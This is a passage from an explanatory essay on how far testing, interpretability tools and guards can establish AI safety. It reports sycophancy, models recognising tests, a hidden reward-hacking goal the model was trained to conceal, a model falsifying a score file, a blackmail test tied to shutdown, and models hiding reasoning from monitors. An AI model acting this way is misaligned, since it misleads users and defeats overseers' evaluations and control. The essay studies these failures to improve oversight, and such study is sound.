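These networks are now old, but random seeds still matter, as Schreiber and Goldstein found when they repeated their training on insecure code. A test result therefore applies only to the set of weights that was tested. If a hospital approves a model and the developer later retrains it by exactly the same procedure, the new model will probably get the same score but may behave differently with a new camera.

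If many models score equally well, a developer may be able to choose one that behaves better without losing accuracy, but will need tests that distinguish between the models to find it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When testers measure the wrong thing, a larger test only makes them more confident of a mistaken conclusion. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how the update passed the company's checks.

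Before the release, OpenAI scored the model on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

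Some of the expert staff who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before but had no test for it among its release checks. It gave the favourable test results more weight than the staff's vague unease and released the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

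OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new reward weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

The trial with users had much the same bias. OpenAI measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which of two answers people preferred, so a model that had learned to please would score well. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the testers did not have a correct way to judge each result. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have measured how much people liked the flattery more precisely, but it would not have removed the bias.

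OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence for them is a matter of judgement and the measured results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to the views of experts who talk to the model.

These changes are sensible, but one case cannot show how much to trust an expert's unease. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they often did, blocking a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would stop many good updates. A vague complaint is probably most useful as a reason to design another test. If someone had followed up on "slightly off" by testing the model in conversations where the user was plainly wrong, OpenAI might have found the problem in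 an afternoon.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers usually assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, an assumption that has become less safe for the most capable language models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder and that dangerous abilities could go undetected.

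A loophole lets a model pass a test without doing what the testers intended. For example, a model might write a program that gives the right answers only on the checker's examples. Testers can often discover this by reading the program. It is harder to deal with a model that recognizes a test, because its answers may be exactly what the testers hoped for.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 900 out of 1,000 tests. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. If it passes all 1,000, the 3/n rule therefore gives an upper limit of 3% on its failure rate in ordinary use, not 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit, however many tests there are. The testers usually don't know how many tests the model recognises.

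This can happen even if a model is not scheming, because test questions often have a recognisable style and training can teach a model to respond to that style in a particular way. Something similar happened with the models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code, and there is no need to assume that those models were hiding anything. Whatever the cause, adding more tests in the same style will not solve the problem. Testers can make their questions more like real ones, or study how the model behaves with real users, although by then some harm may already have occurred.

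### Where testing is enough

Few uses need a failure rate of one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale for how strong the evidence of safety should be, though they call the values speculative. The last column applies the 3/n rule:

| Strength of assurance | Failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Modest | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
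| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion |

They would reserve the last row for risks to human survival. A good team can manage the first row, and many useful programs, such as the one in the MASAI trial, need even less.

Carchidi notes that companies have mostly used language models for work in which failures do not affect critical functions. A user can delete a bad email draft, for example. But the stakes depend on what people use a model for, which can change after testing. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

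Targeted tests can achieve much more than the table implies. For example, a driverless car might fail to stop for 30% of pedestrians in wheelchairs at night. If one in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians involves someone in a wheelchair at night, a thousand encounters chosen at random would have less than a 10% chance of including even one. Ten tests of this situation would have a 97% chance of revealing the fault.

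Targeted tests are also more informative than random ones when the car passes them all. If the car stopped correctly in 100 targeted tests, its failure rate in that situation would be at most about 3%. Because the situation makes up one in 10,000 encounters, it would account for at most about three failures per million encounters. Testers who chose encounters at random would need about a million without a failure to establish the same limit.

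D'Amour and colleagues distinguish several kinds of targeted tests. Testers can compare results between groups, such as skin types, or measure accuracy after a specific change, such as a new camera. They can also alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't, as DeGrave's team did with the side markers. Each test requires someone to think of the group, change or detail first.

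A staged release can catch some problems the testers did not think of. The developer starts with a few users, watches for trouble and expands only as the evidence grows. This works when failures become visible quickly and do limited harm. OpenAI tried its update on a small group but missed the problem, because it was watching for dissatisfaction and the users were pleased.

The aviation industry learns more from experience because it treats a minor incident as a possible warning of a worse one. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and regulators order repairs or, in extreme cases, ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if it keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Developers can repair a learned model too, but this often means retraining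 it. Retraining may also change behavior they meant to keep, so some of the old evidence no longer applies.

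## How much looking inside a model can establish

Developers cannot test a model on every input, and a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. In a large language model, each layer produces thousands of these numbers for every word or part of a word. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these numbers, but working out what they mean takes special tools, mainly probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs.

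### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that checks a model's internal activity for one property, such as whether a user wants help with something harmful. Researchers collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run the model on each and record the activity at one layer. They then fit a weight for each number, much as the bank's training program fitted its coefficients:

probe score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + b

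The a's are the recorded numbers, the w's are the fitted weights, and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the probe classifies the request as harmful. The model does not change.

A probe needs little extra computation because it reads activity the model produces anyway, so it can run on every conversation. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes". But each probe detects only one thing, and someone has to decide what that is and collect examples of it. If the harmful examples happen to be longer than the harmless ones, the probe may learn to detect long requests instead of harmful ones. Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

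### Sparse autoencoders

Probes are little help when nobody knows which property to look for. Examining a network's units one at a time rarely works either, because most respond to many unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by representing each concept as a pattern across several units. Researchers call this superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It converts the activity into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from the list. Its training program looks for the lowest value of

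(rebuilding error)² + λ × sum of feature strengths

λ sets the penalty for complexity, as it does in the formula behind Rudin's list of rules, so the autoencoder learns to describe each moment with as few features as it can.

Suppose a layer had only two units but represented three concepts, with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If the activity is (0.7, 0.7), the autoencoder could rebuild it from the first two concepts at a strength of 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4, or from the third alone at a strength of 1. Training favours the third concept because its total strength is lower, but this is a mistake whenever the first two concepts occur together.

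The result is a large dictionary of unnamed features. People, or another AI system, name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and another for "genres of music that express discontent".

These names are guesses, which researchers can test by changing a feature while keeping the input the same. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a version of its language model Claude, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is much better evidence than a correlation, since nothing else had changed. It shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, although other features may do so too.

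### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how the model gets from one to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described a way to trace some of these steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

The researchers first train a replacement model that imitates the original but is easier to read, using the method in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. In the replacement for Haiku, 30 million features replace the units that process each word. The researchers then run the replacement on one prompt and compute how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the chosen output word. They delete weak connections and group similar features by hand to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one word of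 output.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude itself. The Texas features weakened, while the features for saying a capital hardly changed. The researchers also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they found using a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California.

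Some of these tests are weaker than they look, because the researchers' method holds part of the network fixed during a change, so certain internal effects are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The addition of two-digit numbers is a good example because everyone knows the right answer and the usual method. The graph for 36 + 59 contained two parallel paths:

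| Path | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Claude has in effect memorised the single-digit addition table, as many people have, but instead of carrying a 1, it estimates the size of the sum separately. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, because no other number close to 92 ends in 5.

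The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Claude had to predict the year of publication. The volume numbers count up from 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so the correct year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This test is particularly convincing because the exact change in the last digit could be predicted from the features' labels.

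Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation had the same features as before. The researchers explain that a model learns to add in one way and learns to describe addition in another. Its descriptions imitate explanations in the training data and need not match its own calculation.

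### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are a biased sample because they are the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An auditor who needs to explain a particular harmful answer therefore cannot be sure that a graph will help.

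The replacement model never matches the original exactly. The researchers add the difference back as "error nodes". These make the totals correct, but nobody can interpret them. If an important step passes through an error node, the graph shows that something is missing but not what it is.

The graphs also take as given the model's attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another. The replacement model copies its attention pattern from the original. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the key link between the idea of an opposite and the idea of "large" seemed to run through attention, so the method could not show it. This limitation matters more in long conversations about several people or documents, where much depends on which earlier words the model draws on.

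Chance may also affect what researchers find. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, it often activated features for a line's final word before starting the line. Lindsey and colleagues found these features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The graphs do not show which explanation is correct.

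### A model with a planted goal

Researchers need a model with a known fault to test whether such tools can expose a hidden one. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one by training a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training data described a fictional Oxford study that listed these flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the language model for exploiting some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them, so it did not disclose this objective when asked.

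The model soon acted on other flaws from the list too. For example, it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, although nobody had directly trained it to. It had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models as well as the particular habits.

Anthropic then asked several teams to find out what was wrong. Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded and that some used interpretability tools productively. That is encouraging, because the model had learned to conceal the fault. His brief account does not show how much the tools contributed, since a team might also have found the fault by asking the model for enough recipes and poems.

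Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with attribution graphs. They found a feature that responded to descriptions of the flaws in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When they presented the same 100 questions and statements as plain text, without the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. The model's aim was apparently present whenever it acted as an assistant, even when the topic was unrelated to the flaws.

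They also suppressed this feature and several related ones, and the chance that the model would add a verse about its poem fell from about 48% to 12%. In another conversation, the model ended its answer to a question about law schools with irrelevant advice. Of 50 samples, 42% mentioned calling the emergency services and 56% encouraged the user to vote. With the features suppressed, these shares fell to 6% and 0%.

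These results are good evidence that the features helped cause the behaviour. However, Lindsey and colleagues knew about the planted goal before they began, so they did not have to recognise it among millions of features, as the auditors did.

Another example shows how a successful test can mislead. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", and suppressing the flaw-related features changed this to "vegetables". But the graph showed stronger paths to "chocolate" that did not involve those features. The model had also learned a direct habit of recommending chocolate whenever the subject was food. An investigator who saw only the suppression result might wrongly conclude that the flaw-related features were the main cause.

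### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on the same task, which Marks's exercise had not included. The task was to detect harmful requests sent to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, including requests disguised by jailbreaks.

The researchers trained their detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. The test examples included two unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely than an ordinary probe to rely on accidental details of the training examples.

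An ordinary probe, which used all the numbers in the model's activity, was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single feature from an autoencoder could not even fit the training data. One that used about 20 features handled familiar examples well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

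The team also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. These probes did significantly worse on unfamiliar examples than probes trained on the original activity, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the information about harm.

The autoencoder did help the team discover an accidental difference between its harmful and harmless examples, which the team then removed. For instance, some of the examples ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods gave similar results even for this kind of task. The two studies are not fully independent because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

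In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested whether autoencoders find the right features. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so they made artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real models, but the result is a reason not to treat a list of features as an inventory of the concepts in a model.

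Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but thought the autoencoders could still help people explore an unexplained failure, as in the exercise with the planted goal. Their comparison also gave probes one advantage, because it used thousands of labelled examples of the problem, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have.

By December 2025 the team had moved away from the goal of completely reverse-engineering a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team would instead work on practical safety problems and measure its progress on test tasks. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested. In that research, steering, which simply adds a pattern to the model's activity, had worked better than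 more complex methods.

### Nanda's argument about reliability

Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no current line of research, including interpretability, is likely to yield a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor very powerful models. He writes in a personal capacity and still supports investing in interpretability.

Methods for looking inside a model make mistakes, and researchers have no true account of the model to check them against. It is also hard to prove that something is absent. Someone who finds a feature for deception can test what it does, but someone who finds none may have used a poor tool, examined the wrong layer or overlooked a feature with a misleading label. Nanda thinks tests of behaviour are unreliable too, since a sufficiently intelligent model could get around them. He recommends using both kinds of evidence together.

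This argument is persuasive against Amodei's hope for a scan that developers could rely on. It is weaker as a forecast, because Nanda is judging current lines of research and a new technique could be more reliable. Anthropic announced a promising one 14 months later.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists words that a model is inclined to say at some point, even if it is not about to write them. The researchers measure how a tiny change in the activity at one layer would affect the final layer, at the current word and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

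word scores = U × J × activity

where U is the model's own last step, which turns activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The words with the highest scores form the readout. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text and keeps the model's general tendency to put an idea into words.

In one experiment, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Its output contained only the sentence, but "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" at later layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a causal test of such readouts, in which Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared partway through the calculation, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant",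 the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the model's activity. The researchers found that without them, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French, but continued the passage in Spanish when asked to carry on.

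This division matters for audits because the lens seems best suited to exposing a plan that the model has to work out. A fault that works more like a habit, as the direct path to chocolate did, might never appear in the readout.

### Audits before release

Anthropic has used the lens on models it was preparing for release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file to make the results look better. As it wrote the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's readout. The testers could have caught the false score by running the system again, but the lens gave them evidence that the edit was not an innocent mistake.

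The lens revealed more about a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage code. When they gave it ordinary programming requests, the readout at the start of its response included words such as "secretly" and "fraud", even where the code it went on to write looked normal. The readout for an unmodified model contained nothing similar. As with the planted goal, though, the researchers knew in advance that something was wrong.

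Anthropic also re-examined a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout while it was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test.

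Nanda urges some caution about this result in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Suppressing a pattern also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding word, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some of the effect to be real, because the original model refrained from blackmail even in runs where it did not mention a test.

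His overall verdict is favourable. He repeated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer, and planned to try the lens on Google's Gemini. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations for strange behaviour but less good at confirming them. It works with single words or parts of words, so it can miss ideas that need several words. He also expects many false alarms. He does not think the lens will reliably flag everything important, but adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar".

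Nanda hopes that Anthropic's future model cards (also called system cards), the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, will include what the lens reveals. To show progress towards Anthropic's 2027 target of reliably detecting most problems, those reports would have to include failures as well as striking examples. Anthropic describes several cases in which the lens exposed a problem but doesn't estimate how often it would miss one, and calls the lens "undoubtedly an imperfect method". On this evidence, the lens is a useful new tool for investigators, but Anthropic is still well short of its target.

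The same research also raises a difficulty for future audits. Anthropic trained a model on the responses it would give if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved less dishonestly in the tasks themselves, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the readout. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers suppressed the patterns corresponding to these words, so the patterns had contributed to it. But finding "honest" in the readout of a model trained this way should reassure an auditor less than it would have before, because the training made the word more likely to appear.

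### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than the model's internal activity, and Nanda calls it incredibly useful for monitoring current models. A model can do only a limited number of calculation steps for each word it produces, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

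On easier problems, a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Claude didn't need to write out any steps to add 36 and 59, and its explanation of how it did so was wrong. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had started from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, though its written steps looked like an ordinary forward calculation. They warn that it may not be acceptable for doctors to rely on a model's written reasoning about a patient.

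Models may also leave out what matters most. The model with the planted goal had learned not to mention it. Nanda points out that models can recognise that someone is probably reading their reasoning. He also expects more capable models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which could let them hide the most worrying steps.

Investigators can check whether a written step affects a model's answer by changing the step and letting the model continue. If a model writes that a patient weighs 60 kilograms and then calculates a dose, changing the figure to 80 should change the dose. If the dose stays the same, the model probably got it some other way. A changed dose would confirm that the written weight affected the answer, but something the model never wrote down could have affected it too.

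### From one finding to a claim of safety

Internal evidence is most useful for finding faults, because a suspicion can be worth following up without being certain. If "fraud" appears in the readout on a routine programming request, an investigator can inspect the code, run it and look for sabotage. A false alarm wastes some time, but the tool is useful if it leads to even one serious fault that other people can confirm.

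Explaining a single case takes stronger evidence. Investigators need to change the suspected cause inside the original model and see the output change as they predicted, as happened with the capital of California and the year 1998. They should also look for other causes, as the chocolate example shows. A good explanation of one answer may not apply to the next, because an attribution graph describes only one prompt.

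A claim that a model has no serious fault is much harder to support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of every 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden goal. A scan detects 80% of these and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others:

| | Scan raises an alarm | Scan finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 models with the goal | 40 | 10 |
| 950 models without it | 95 | 855 |

Only about 30% of the alarms are correct, so each needs further investigation. Of the 865 models with a clean scan, 10 still have the goal, so a clean scan lowers the risk from 5% to about 1.2%. That reduction is well worth having, but it falls far short of the assurance Amodei wants for a model capable of seizing power.

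In practice nobody knows the 80% figure either. Researchers could estimate it by planting goals in models and counting how many the scan finds. If it found all 20 of 20 planted goals, it could still miss up to about 14% of such goals, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. That limit also assumes that goals that arise by accident resemble planted ones, but a goal deliberately trained into a model using documents that describe it may well be easier to find.

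Developers can make narrower claims with more confidence. If they suppress the features behind a known fault and the model then answers 1,000 relevant prompts correctly, they have evidence that the repair worked. But that evidence comes from testing the model's outputs, so it covers only prompts of that kind, and the 3/n rule limits what it can establish.

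## Whether safeguards can make up for a model nobody fully understands

Neither tests nor tools for looking inside a model can yet rule out a rare, serious failure. Engineers may still be able to build a safe system around such a model if something else catches its mistakes. Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 uses, and a guard that checks its output misses one in 1,000 of those failures. If the guard's misses are independent of whatever made the model fail, the whole system fails at a rate of

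1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million

By the 3/n rule, it takes 3 million clean tests to establish a failure rate of one in a million directly. If the model and its guard fail independently, 6,000 clean tests can establish the same rate, with 3,000 showing that the model fails at most once in 1,000 times and 3,000 showing the same for the guard. Nobody has to explain the model for this to work, but the assumption of independence is often false.

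### Shared causes

Suppose the model and the guard use the same camera, and a tenth of the model's failures happen when the lens is dirty. The guard misses all of those. If s is the share of the model's failures with a cause that also defeats the guard, then

system failure rate = model failure rate × (s + (1 − s) × guard's miss rate)

With s at 10%, this is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about one in 10,000. The system is still ten times better than the model alone, but it is 100 times worse than the first calculation promised. The table shows what happens if engineers then improve the guard:

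| Share of the model's failures that also defeat the guard | Guard misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Guard misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 910,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the bottom row, making the guard ten times better achieves almost nothing. A second camera would help far more.

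Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. The risk is hard to measure in advance because testing the model and the guard separately does not show how often they fail together. To show that the guard misses no more than one in 1,000 of the model's failures, testers need about 3,000 real failures, all of which the guard catches. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses takes about 3 million uses to produce that many, so relying on two safeguards no longer reduces the testing needed. Testers can save time by provoking failures, but only if these resemble those in ordinary use.

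### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by different people would fail independently. A system would run several versions at once and use the output that the majority agreed on. Some enthusiasts argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

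John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with students at two American universities. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how 27 students, working separately, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted version.

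Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They do not blame the specification,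 which earlier researchers had already tried out, and the shared mistakes occurred across both universities.

Their figures also show how much a second program would have helped. A program picked at random failed about 700 times in the million tests. Two picked at random failed together about 13 times, compared with less than once if their failures had been independent. A system that ran both and stopped whenever they disagreed would therefore have cut undetected failures at least 50-fold. That is a large improvement, but with independent failures the reduction would have been nearly 2,000-fold.

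The experiment's programs had at most about 1,000 lines, most of the students had little professional experience, and the researchers warn that other tasks might give different results. Supporters of the method attacked the paper, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The researchers had claimed only that engineers may overestimate the benefit of using several versions, not that the method does not work. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the failure rates life-critical software requires.

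### Language models that share mistakes

Developers now often use one language model to check another. The models may come from different companies, but they were trained on much of the same text, which is good reason to suspect that they share mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More worryingly, more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

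They also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. If both models give Sydney as the capital of Australia, the marker accepts the mistake. Each marker scored weaker models too high, and often inflated the scores of models from its own company even more. It also scored stronger models too low, because it could not recognise a right answer to a question it had got wrong.

These percentages are not the s in the formula. They describe which wrong answer two models give when both fail, not how often a guard fails when the model does. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since exam questions usually include one especially tempting wrong answer. And checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A model that cannot find a flaw in its own proof might still detect that a program has crashed.

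Two newer papers support the same conclusion, though each needs a similar caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but those figures come from research published in 2014, which used different questions. Some correlation is also expected among sensible forecasters, because they are all wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

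*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper concludes that improvements must come from better models or better access to the law, "not from consensus". That seems right for voting, but a law firm could still use disagreement by sending a lawyer every question on which the models differed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 can have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. How much work this would save depends on how often the models disagree.

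### What a guard needs

Suppose a hospital uses a model to recommend doses of a drug whose safe maximum is 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (the numbers are invented). A short conventional program multiplies the patient's weight by 2 and blocks any larger dose. For a 60-kilogram patient, it blocks a recommendation of 600 milligrams.

The program can do this because the limit is a number it can check. Like the program that keeps a drone inside its airspace, it enforces only its limit. It cannot determine whether 110 milligrams is right for this patient, who may need only 60.

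The guard also needs a source of information separate from the model's. If a nurse types 160 kilograms instead of 60, the model may recommend far too high a dose, and a guard that reads the same record will allow up to 320 milligrams. A guard connected directly to the scales would catch the mistake, even with the same arithmetic.

Finally, the system needs a safe fallback for when the guard rejects a dose. The hospital could hold the dose until a pharmacist has checked it, which is fine for most drugs, but the delay could kill a patient who needs the drug within minutes. Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that handled this differently. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg, and if their outputs differed, the lights turned red and the trains stopped. An Airbus A310 cannot stop in mid-air, so when the outputs of the two programs that controlled its slats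 and flaps differed, the system disconnected, and the crew had backup procedures for flying on and landing.

False alarms can ruin even a guard with all three. If the model fails once in 1,000 uses and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of good outputs, staff will see about ten false alarms for every real one. They may well start to overrule the guard without checking the output, or ask an engineer to make it less sensitive.

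### Why a car's guard has to recognise people

The rule that a self-driving car must not hit anybody is harder for a guard to check than it seems, because the guard has to act well before the car gets close. A car travelling at 45 miles an hour takes about 29 metres and nearly three seconds to stop under firm braking of 7 metres per second squared. In that time a pedestrian walks about four metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane, so the guard must start braking while the person is still a full lane away.

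An automatic braking safeguard can't brake for everything a lane away, because that includes parked cars, lampposts, overtaking traffic and people waiting on the pavement. So it usually needs a learned model of its own, which may miss the same things as the model it guards.

A simple emergency brake that reacts to any solid object within 15 metres would slow a car from 45 to about 31 miles an hour before impact. This could save a life, but it justifies a much weaker claim than "the car will not hit anybody".

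Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining learned and conventional guards. The outer guard may use a learned model to recognise people, as long as a simpler or different guard checks it and the last guard in the chain is conventional software that engineers can verify. They compare this to established ways of using bought-in software of uncertain quality in critical equipment. They also recommend giving guards different designs and dividing the operating domain into small parts. These measures make the guard depend less on any one learned model, but they do not give it a verified way of recognising a pedestrian.

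### The crash in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented case of such safeguards failing together. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to recordings from the car's sensors, software and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence for the last six seconds:

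| Seconds before impact | What the software took the woman for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
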